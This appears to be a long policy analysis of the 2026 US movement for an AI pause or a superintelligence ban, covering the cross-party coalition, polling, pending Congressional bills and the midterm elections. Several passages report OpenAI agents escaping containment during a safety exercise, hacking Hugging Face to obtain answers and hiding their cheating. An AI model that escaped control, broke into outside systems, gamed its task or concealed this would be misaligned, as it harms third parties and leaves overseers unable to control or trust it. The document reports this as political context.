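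The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Their signatures do not necessarily show support for a pause. Hardin (2026) wrote in FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the signatories wanted "secure innovation" rather than a slowdown. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants companies to develop powerful AI tools "rapidly", as long as they stop short of autonomous machines smarter than people.

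Under such a prohibition, companies could keep building stronger models until they approached superintelligence, while a pause would stop them at or near the level of existing systems. The difference might be smaller in practice, because nobody can be sure in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a cautious regulator might have to stop runs well below that level.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

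In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans. None knew who else was coming until they walked in, according to an article reproduced in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president.

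The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4, 2026. It sets out 33 principles, although some news reports counted 34, under five themes: human control of AI; limits on concentrated power; the protection of childhood, family and community life; personal liberty; and the accountability of AI companies.

The principle on superintelligence repeats the October 2025 demand almost word for word, with the same two conditions for ending the prohibition. Several other principles would also require demanding laws:

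- Developers could not design AI systems to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Highly autonomous systems that humans might not be able to control would need an independent review before development began, and the reviewers could forbid them.
- Companies would have to test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts.
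- Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for an AI system that caused catastrophic harm, or for a prohibited system aimed at children.

The rule against autonomous self-improvement might affect companies sooner than the prohibition on superintelligence, because it concerns how a system works rather than how capable it is. Much of the rest is easy to support. For example, few people oppose "Shared Prosperity", and the principle of that name does not mention taxes or any other way to share prosperity.

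The signatories also agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. A pastor who signed because of the passage on family and faith has not promised to support prison for executives. The Declaration leaves out China, which its supporters disagree about most sharply, and data centres, which they have protested about most.

### What each group fears and wants

Members of the coalition have described their concerns in speeches, interviews and endorsements:

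| Group | Prominent members | Main fears | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer, Joe Allen | The power of technology "oligarchs"; machines replacing people | Executive action on AI; no US technology for China; a halt to data centre projects |
| Progressives | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, Public Citizen | Mass job losses; concentrated wealth; surveillance | A treaty with China; a ban on superintelligence; stronger privacy laws |
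| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | Use of students' data and performers' work to train AI | Safety rules; consent and payment for the use of creative work |
| Religious and family groups | Walter Kim, Institute for Family Studies | AI displacing the family and the human person | AI within moral limits, as a tool that helps people |
| Bereaved parents | Megan Garcia | Chatbots and social media that harm children | Strong child safety laws |
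| AI safety advocates | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Loss of human control, possibly extinction | Evidence of safety before anyone builds superintelligence |

Some of these groups could win what they want without any limit on how powerful AI becomes. The teachers' union, for example, has reached an agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training. Its president, Randi Weingarten, described the deal to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, as the kind of solution that appears when Congress does not act. Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn had been discussing roughly such a trade.

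The groups' different reasons for supporting a prohibition would also matter in deciding when to end it. An AI researcher who fears losing control of a superintelligent system might accept one if it were proven controllable. That proof would not satisfy Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of trying "to supplant the human person and our families" (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). A controllable superintelligence could still do that, and could still take people's jobs. All these groups can support the same sentence for now because it includes the condition of public buy-in, and each can hope the public will share its objection.

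The coalition's members don't even agree on what "safety" means. Gage points out in *The AI Factions* that it means preventing extinction to AI safety advocates, preventing bias and discrimination to AI ethics researchers, and protecting children to many Trump supporters.

### Sanders, Bannon and China

FLI brought many of these people together again on September 15, 2026, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people attended. The announced speakers included Blackburn, Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Casar, and San Francisco's Catholic archbishop, Salvatore Cordileone.

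When the Assembly met, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for slower AI development that weekend, and President Trump had replied that the industry's warnings were exaggerated, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States.

Sanders told the audience that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. He wanted Trump to use his summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon, who spoke after him, agreed that technology companies had too much power, but he wanted the US to "quarantine" its AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and give China no chips or other American technology. *AI alarm brings Bernie,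 Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes both speeches. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, described the two men's proposals as "far apart".

Both proposals are meant to answer Johnson's objection. Under Sanders's treaty, neither country would get ahead, because both would stop. If Bannon's quarantine worked, China would fall far enough behind for the US to slow down safely. A president could in theory combine them by withholding chips until China agreed to a treaty, but the US would find it hard to negotiate mutual laboratory inspections while trying to cut off all contact between the two AI industries. Supporters could leave China out of a pause bill, as they left it out of the Declaration, but then they would have no common answer to the argument that Trump and Johnson use most.

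They also disagree about who should act. Sanders and Casar had announced a bill, while Bannon said Congress would take too long. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said (Stan, 2026, *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*). An executive order would avoid the filibuster, but the next president could cancel it. The president would also have to sign it, and he had just dismissed the warnings. Sanders, speaking from the same stage, called the president's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing."

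The day after the Assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. This was firmer support than Sanders had found in August among possible Democratic presidential candidates.

### Doubts about extinction and surveillance

Some people on the left suspect that warnings about extinction serve the AI industry. They reason that if AI seems dangerous enough, governments will let a few large companies manage it under rules that keep competitors out. Spitfire News raised this possibility after its reporter attended a March 2026 town hall in Manhattan hosted by Humans First, a new group that then had both a left and a right wing. The reporter wrote that critics had called organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, which helped create Humans First, a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies. The center disputed this.

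The suspicion has some basis, because part of the money behind the push for AI regulation comes from the industry. Gage reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic, its only disclosed donor. But the theory explains support for licences and safety tests much better than support for a pause, because a pause would stop the largest companies' own next models.

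Not everyone on the right believes the warnings either. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's *War Room* podcast who helped start Humans First, was never convinced that AI would bring collective ruin. He told Transformer (*The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*) that the warnings could still be the basis of a social movement, even if they were exaggerated. He himself objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of human life. So the coalition can hold together without agreeing on the risk, but some members may be satisfied with much less than a pause.

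The dispute over age checks that divided supporters and opponents of KOSA has also arisen in the coalition's work on AI policy. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan town hall raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. Meanwhile, Humans First was supporting a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for a child to have an account with a chatbot companion. A Spitfire News reporter thought companies would probably have to check everyone's identity to comply. The reporter also worried that Trump's administration and Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis would enforce laws that Democrats had helped to pass.

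Labour is also split. Construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring, according to Gage, and resist talk of a moratorium. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has not settled on one position for all its members.

### Working together at protests

On July 18, 2026, people held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states. Humans First, by then a conservative group, had announced the day of action. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where residents oppose a project by the computing company CoreWeave. Tony Faber, who runs a small anti-Trump protest nearby, stood there with Jennifer Wilkes, a Trump supporter. "The best thing that ever happened is CoreWeave brought our political parties together," Wilkes said.

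Before the event, Renee Spaziani, one of the local organisers, received an email from progressives worried about Humans First's conservative ties. On the day, a journalist told her that Amy Kremer, the group's chair, had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Kremer did not take part in the attack. Spaziani told Transformer that her focus was on the data centre. Some conservatives also criticised Humans First because liberals had brought anti-Trump signs to its protests, Axios reported.

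Appearing together in public takes much less trust than running an organisation together. Humans First launched publicly in March, with Kremer leading its conservative wing and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, leading its liberal wing. In April it became a purely conservative group, and the liberal wing began to form a separate organisation, which McCoy later left. Allen quit over the split. Kremer said that members of a movement have to trust its leaders, and that her supporters and McCoy's disagreed about Trump. According to Transformer, attacks from well-connected conservatives also contributed significantly to the split.

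The split may be less serious than it looks. If their leaders stay in touch, separate left and right groups could still cooperate on AI when it suits them, as the groups behind the Second Chance Act did.

But the July protesters wanted to stop buildings, and many of them might not object to more powerful AI. A march in London in February came closer to demanding a pause. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, telling the crowd that groups with very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

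### What voters support

Polls show that Republican and Democratic voters are about equally uneasy about AI, while their representatives in Congress are much further apart. In a 2025 Pew Research poll cited by Transformer, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails.

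These questions were about worry and safeguards, and a voter can be worried and want safeguards without wanting companies to stop. The question closest to a pause was in the poll that FLI released with its October 2025 statement, where 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the same poll, 73 percent supported robust regulation and only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. FLI did not give a party breakdown or sample size in its announcement.

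The 64 percent figure probably overstates support for a pause. The question was about superintelligence, which did not yet exist, and it included a condition that sounds like common sense. Respondents did not have to weigh safety against cures for disease or the risk that China would get ahead. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, overstated the results further when he said 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure covers everyone who did not choose the status quo, presumably including people with no opinion.

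Voters also seem to worry more about other AI risks than about threats to human existence. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked those threats lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The finding is fairly credible, since the foundation would have preferred the opposite result.

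Opposition to data centres is more immediate. An Annenberg survey of 1,320 people in June and July 2026, cited by Gage, found that 61 percent of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14 percent supported one. Gage puts opposition at three quarters of Democrats and nearly two thirds of Republicans. These numbers give politicians good reason to promise safeguards or fight a local project, but much less reason to propose a pause.

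### Did one organisation assemble the coalition?

Critics in Silicon Valley and on the right say AI safety organisations have manufactured this movement. The charge is partly fair as a description of the movement's public events. FLI organised the superintelligence statement and the Assembly, and coordinated the work on the Declaration. It also wrote the Declaration's preamble, according to Keep the Future Human (2026), and ran an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in five states. It had been asking for a pause since 2023, long before most of its new allies took an interest.

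Humans First also owes its start to an AI safety organisation. Two people at the Center for AI Safety registered it as a company in January 2026, and the center lent it money that it had not repaid by the summer. By early 2024 the center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic. Transformer, which reported these links, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

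But conservative prison reform also had outside funders, and they did not make its conservatives insincere. Allen had discussed transhumanism on Bannon's podcast for five years before he helped start Humans First. The fight against the ban on state AI laws came nearly four months before FLI's statement, and the governors and state legislators in it were defending laws they had already passed. The charge is especially weak against local protesters such as Wilkes, who belongs to about six volunteer groups in New Jersey and did not recognise the name Humans First.

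The evangelical climate campaign is a more worrying comparison than prison reform. Its funders already had a policy and looked for conservatives to make it respectable. FLI's demand on superintelligence has a similar history, since it appears in the Declaration almost unchanged from a statement FLI had organised three months earlier. The passages on children, family and religious liberty seem to come more from other members, who helped write the text in workshops. These members therefore have strong reasons of their own to oppose AI companies, but the call to prohibit superintelligence still depends heavily on FLI.

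FLI has also been much less discreet than the Pew Charitable Trusts, which let conservatives take the credit for prison reform. FLI's name is on the statement, the Declaration and the Assembly, so opponents can easily present conservative signatories as its recruits.

### Credibility and trust

Kremer has much of the ideological credibility that Charles Colson brought to prison reform. She helped found the Tea Party movement and created several organisations that supported Trump, so few people can plausibly call her a liberal. Still, the Daily Wire, a conservative site, called Humans First more "an ideological patchwork" than a conservative group. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House. Kremer's record also makes some progressives reluctant to stand next to her, as Spaziani discovered.

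Colson had also spent decades building a following, while the relationships in the AI coalition are much newer. Many of its members first met in New Orleans in January 2026, and Kremer had not heard of effective altruism, the philosophy that inspired many AI safety organisations and their donors, until a few months before Transformer interviewed her. The coalition does have some older ties to build on. Casar has been looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, an issue on which the two wings have worked together for more than a decade.

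FLI clearly has what Bean and Teles called convening power. It is less clear whether the people it convenes would keep supporting a pause under pressure from their own side. Richard Cizik of the National Association of Evangelicals gave way to such pressure over the climate statement. Walter Kim, of the same association, has so far been steadier on AI. He signed the superintelligence statement, endorsed the Declaration about four months later, and was listed as a speaker for the Assembly. Bannon supported all three. But none of these required either man to back a particular bill against the president's wishes.

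## How far have cross-party AI bills got in Congress?

By December 2026 members of Congress had drafted at least seven notable bills on advanced AI or data centres, and neither chamber had passed any of them. Five have sponsors from both parties. The other two, which would stop companies from building something, come from Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them.

The table runs from the weakest demand to the strongest, though the order in the middle is debatable:

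| Bill | What it would do | Announced sponsors | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill | Require a way for humans to shut an AI system down | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | In the House, no floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from the largest developers | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) and three others | Introduced in July, revised outline in November |
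| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Have the government evaluate and monitor advanced AI | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced, no floor vote |
| Senate safety draft | Require reasonable precautions; possibly let the government block unsafe models | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | No agreed text when talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Create an agency to set standards, with an emergency power to shut models down | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Outline released in November |
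| Data centre moratorium | Halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Proposed, no floor vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Unveiled in September, no floor vote |

### Audits, evaluations and a kill switch

A kill switch is the smallest demand, because a company could build any model it liked as long as people could turn it off. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has promoted his kill switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, more actively since AI researchers' warnings in September. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy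 and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

But a switch helps only after someone notices a problem. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios reported that they hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

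The FRONTIER Act would make large developers more open about such risks. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements that increase with developer size, including independent audits, incident reports and ongoing risk assessments. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill and hoped for a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

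Lori Trahan's revised outline of November 19 adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, when an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think this version might have a chance of passing quickly. But listing a risk for companies to assess is much milder than forbidding them to create it.

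Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the government do more of the checking itself. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and bar companies from releasing an advanced system unless they take part. In September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

Many groups in the left-right coalition asked for measures of similar strength. The day after Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government to write and enforce safety standards, require independent audits, and let states go further. They called these demands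 a minimum, but they did not ask for a pause.

### The Senate bill that stalled

In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Semafor, September 10), Gold (2026) reported that insiders saw only one AI bill with any chance of passing before 2027. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar was writing it with two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. Its sponsors therefore already controlled two of the points where bills are usually blocked.

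The negotiators considered requiring AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz described its purpose more narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

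By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two sides did not agree on the bill and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). That session had little room for a markup because, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), Congress had to fund the government by December 11 and also wanted to finish the annual defence bill.

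A dispute over preemption probably contributed to the stalemate, since it has been a problem for nearly every other cross-party bill. Jacobs and Beyer said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws, and many Democrats considered that reason enough to reject it. In October Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, published a plan for "constant oversight" of advanced models that did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, who first suggested the state-law ban that the Senate rejected in 2025, replied that there could be no compromise without preemption.

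Trahan's switch to floor preemption may win over Democrats but lose Republican support, because a single national standard was a large part of what Republicans were getting in return for new regulation. The coalition's best-known success was defeating preemption in the form of the state-law ban. That leaves a harder problem for anyone trying to pass a federal law, since Republicans want preemption in exchange for their votes.

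In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that California should be able to limit recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with legislators on the recommendations starting in January. A strict California law would give companies a reason to bargain for a federal one, a little like the expiry date that forced senators to bargain over phone records in 2015.

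### Where Republican sponsors disappear

Republican sponsorship does not decline steadily as the bills get stronger. Two of the three senators behind the safety draft, which might let the government block a model, are Republicans, but only one of the two sponsors of the much weaker kill switch bill is. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican among its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published the act's outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

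No Republicans are listed on the bills that would stop construction or development. This suggests that some Republicans would let the government inspect a dangerous product, and perhaps keep it off the market, but would not stop companies from building it.

Seven bills are too few to establish this firmly. A sponsor who wants a bill to look bipartisan needs only one partner from the other party, so having one sponsor from each party is weak evidence of how many Republicans would vote for it. Both of the strongest bills also come from Sanders, a democratic socialist whom most Republicans would hesitate to join on anything, so nobody knows how a pause bill written by a conservative would do.

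Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Donald Trump, said a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had convinced him that "we must slow down development" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Hawley has opened an inquiry into AI's risk to human existence but has not sponsored a pause.

### The data centre moratorium

The moratorium proposed by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would last until Congress passed a law to stop AI companies from releasing products that threaten workers' welfare, civil rights or the future of humanity. The bill cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause and its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

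The bill would also block exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people, workers and the environment from AI. Companies could otherwise evade the moratorium by building abroad. The condition is so broad that few countries would clearly meet it, and American allies would probably object strongly.

The moratorium would not apply to existing data centres, and better methods let companies do more with the same chips. The later bill by Sanders and Greg Casar addresses AI development directly.

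### How the Sanders–Casar bill would work

The Sanders–Casar pause on "advanced AI development" would begin on Congress's order, without needing an accident or test result to trigger it. By contrast, Meta and OpenAI would decide for themselves when to stop. Sanders's office quotes them as saying they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would end the pause once a new federal agency was running and had set clear safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The Future of Life Institute's statement would allow superintelligence if scientists agreed it was safe and the public accepted it.

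A cabinet member would lead the new agency, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, and a board of experts would advise it. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

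People who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company.

The definition of superintelligence is wider than its name suggests. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that can plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government or the disempowerment of humanity.

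The scope of the permanent ban depends heavily on the word "match". On the day Sanders announced the proposal, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a human. If a regulator agreed, the ban might apply to a product OpenAI was already selling. A separate rule would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or change their own functions. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating, so a strict regulator could apply this rule to existing systems too.

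Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. His office could make this clearer by narrowing the bill's definitions. Until then, opponents can fairly say the bill might withdraw existing models as well as delay new ones.

The terms for ending the pause would give its supporters an unusual advantage, because delay, which usually helps opponents of regulation, would extend the pause. If Congress failed to fund the department, or the Senate refused to confirm its head, companies would have to keep waiting. But a president who disliked the pause could set up the department quickly with lenient rules, so the bill depends heavily on who runs the executive branch when it takes effect.

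The US would pause without waiting for other countries. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls. The AI and State departments would handle the diplomacy together. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. The bill would require the government to try to persuade China to stop or to obstruct it, but does not guarantee that China would stop.

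Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill was endorsed by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies it would restrain. Cappelletti nevertheless thought it was unlikely to pass. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had tried to win over conservatives during the fight over state AI laws, did not endorse the bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". His hesitation is a bad sign, because a pause bill would need support from the conservatives his group tries to reach.

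### Johnson, Trump and the industry's money

In mid-September Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. He told NBC that he would call members back for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned Congress against hurrying into rules it did not understand. He preferred a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. Without the Speaker's agreement, a bill that passed the Senate would have stalled in the House.

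Trump was more hostile. In a post on September 14, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". At the United Nations the following week, he said he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology and that whoever won superintelligence would win. Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, so it is hard to imagine Trump signing their bill.

He has moved slightly since. In October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the force used its first meeting to order a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models. Ordering a report is a more serious response than calling the danger a hoax, but it does not restrict anyone.

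Leading the Future, the AI industry's political fund, was supposed to discourage members of both parties from regulating AI. It launched with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But it reported no new donations in the quarter before the election and lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups favouring AI safeguards did well.

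One loss during a Democratic landslide is weak evidence that the money no longer matters. The money's main effect may come earlier, when a nervous member decides not to sponsor a bill. But the loss probably makes the next threat less frightening, and members can now seek support from rival groups with their own money.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The Hugging Face attack had already made politicians nervous when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September. Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation largely motivated the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks, according to sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

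AI companies then asked for regulation. OpenAI said it would lobby for mandatory national safety requirements and for global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Leaders of Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI also called for slower development. AI-related shares fell around the world on September 14.

Some investors close to the administration shared Vice President Vance's suspicion of these requests. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said companies that thought AI was moving too fast should slow down on their own. But Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would benefit from it.

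Sacks's advice also fails to address the problem the companies describe, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose to one that does not. A law binding all of them would remove much of the risk from US competitors, but not the risk from Chinese ones.

A company that asks for regulation may not accept a strict version of it. Gold reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". OpenAI may therefore be content with a modest law. At Anthropic, some employees asked whether the company should stop training stronger models even if its competitors carried on. Amodei rejected the idea, according to a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun that Hashim and colleagues quoted.

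Amodei rejected a halt by Anthropic alone, and might take a different view of a law that bound every company. But the two companies' leaders had asked for safety rules and a slower pace, not a halt. Industry support could therefore help Congress pass a modest AI law while making a pause look unnecessary.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won a large victory in both chambers. WilmerHale, a law firm with technology clients, counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, with a few races undecided (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January.

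WilmerHale's most confident prediction is that Democratic chairs will investigate AI companies. Chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the votes of 60 senators or the president's signature. The firm expects them to examine how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and what financial ties the companies have to the administration. It also advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress. Hearings could make the companies' old promises to stop development much harder to ignore.

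WilmerHale also expects a sharp rise in legislative activity, but Hashim (2026) goes considerably further. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer the day after the election, he predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models and override fewer state laws. He reasoned that 56 Democratic senators would need only four Republicans to end a filibuster, and that Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat.

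The forecast assumes that every Democratic senator would support the same bill. It also assumes that Trump would sign it, perhaps because he blamed his advisers for the loss and because companies had softened their opposition. That is possible but speculative. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take every House Democrat and about 30 House Republicans, as well as the Republicans needed in the Senate. Before the election, Basu thought consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whichever party won Congress.

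Even Hashim, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the AI safety movement, did not predict a pause. He suggested that a moratorium on data centres might get serious consideration. Nearly all local ballot measures against data centres passed, which makes that more plausible than it was a year ago.

The election also gave Democrats a less specific mandate than their majorities suggest. In a poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the victory partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. AI could have influenced some voters through worries about jobs or electricity bills without being their main issue, but those voters have not asked for a ban on superintelligence.

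### Is AI becoming a Democratic cause?

The case that AI regulation is a partisan issue has grown much stronger since the summer. Barack Obama has privately urged Democrats to make AI a top priority. Hakeem Jeffries, their House leader, is reportedly open to a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and Cantwell has published her own plan. Trump and Johnson have meanwhile committed the Republican leadership to resisting strict rules. The party that chairs the committees in January will also produce most of the bills.

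Democrats disagree on what those bills should do, however. One party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Their article, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describes progressives led by Sanders as united around moratoriums and protection for workers. Business-friendly Democrats prefer to "pace" AI development, which might mean limiting how much computing power a company spends on research. Others want to start with disclosure rules that some states already have.

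Democrats whose committees already oversee AI could resist even the select committee. Party leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had proposed the FRONTIER Act without going through them. A party that had fully adopted the cause would have settled more of these disputes before taking power.

Some Republicans remain involved. Guthrie partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act, and Hawley and Maloy have put their names to bills with real federal oversight. Republican voters are as worried about AI as Democrats are. In polling reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 17 percent of 2024 Trump voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters.

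AI regulation is becoming a Democratic issue, but so far the only faction to take up an AI pause is the party's progressive wing. Progressive support gives the pause committed sponsors and a place in the party's internal debate. It also makes it easier for Republican leaders to dismiss the pause as a left-wing project, so the pause could lose conservative allies before Democratic leaders have decided whether to support it.
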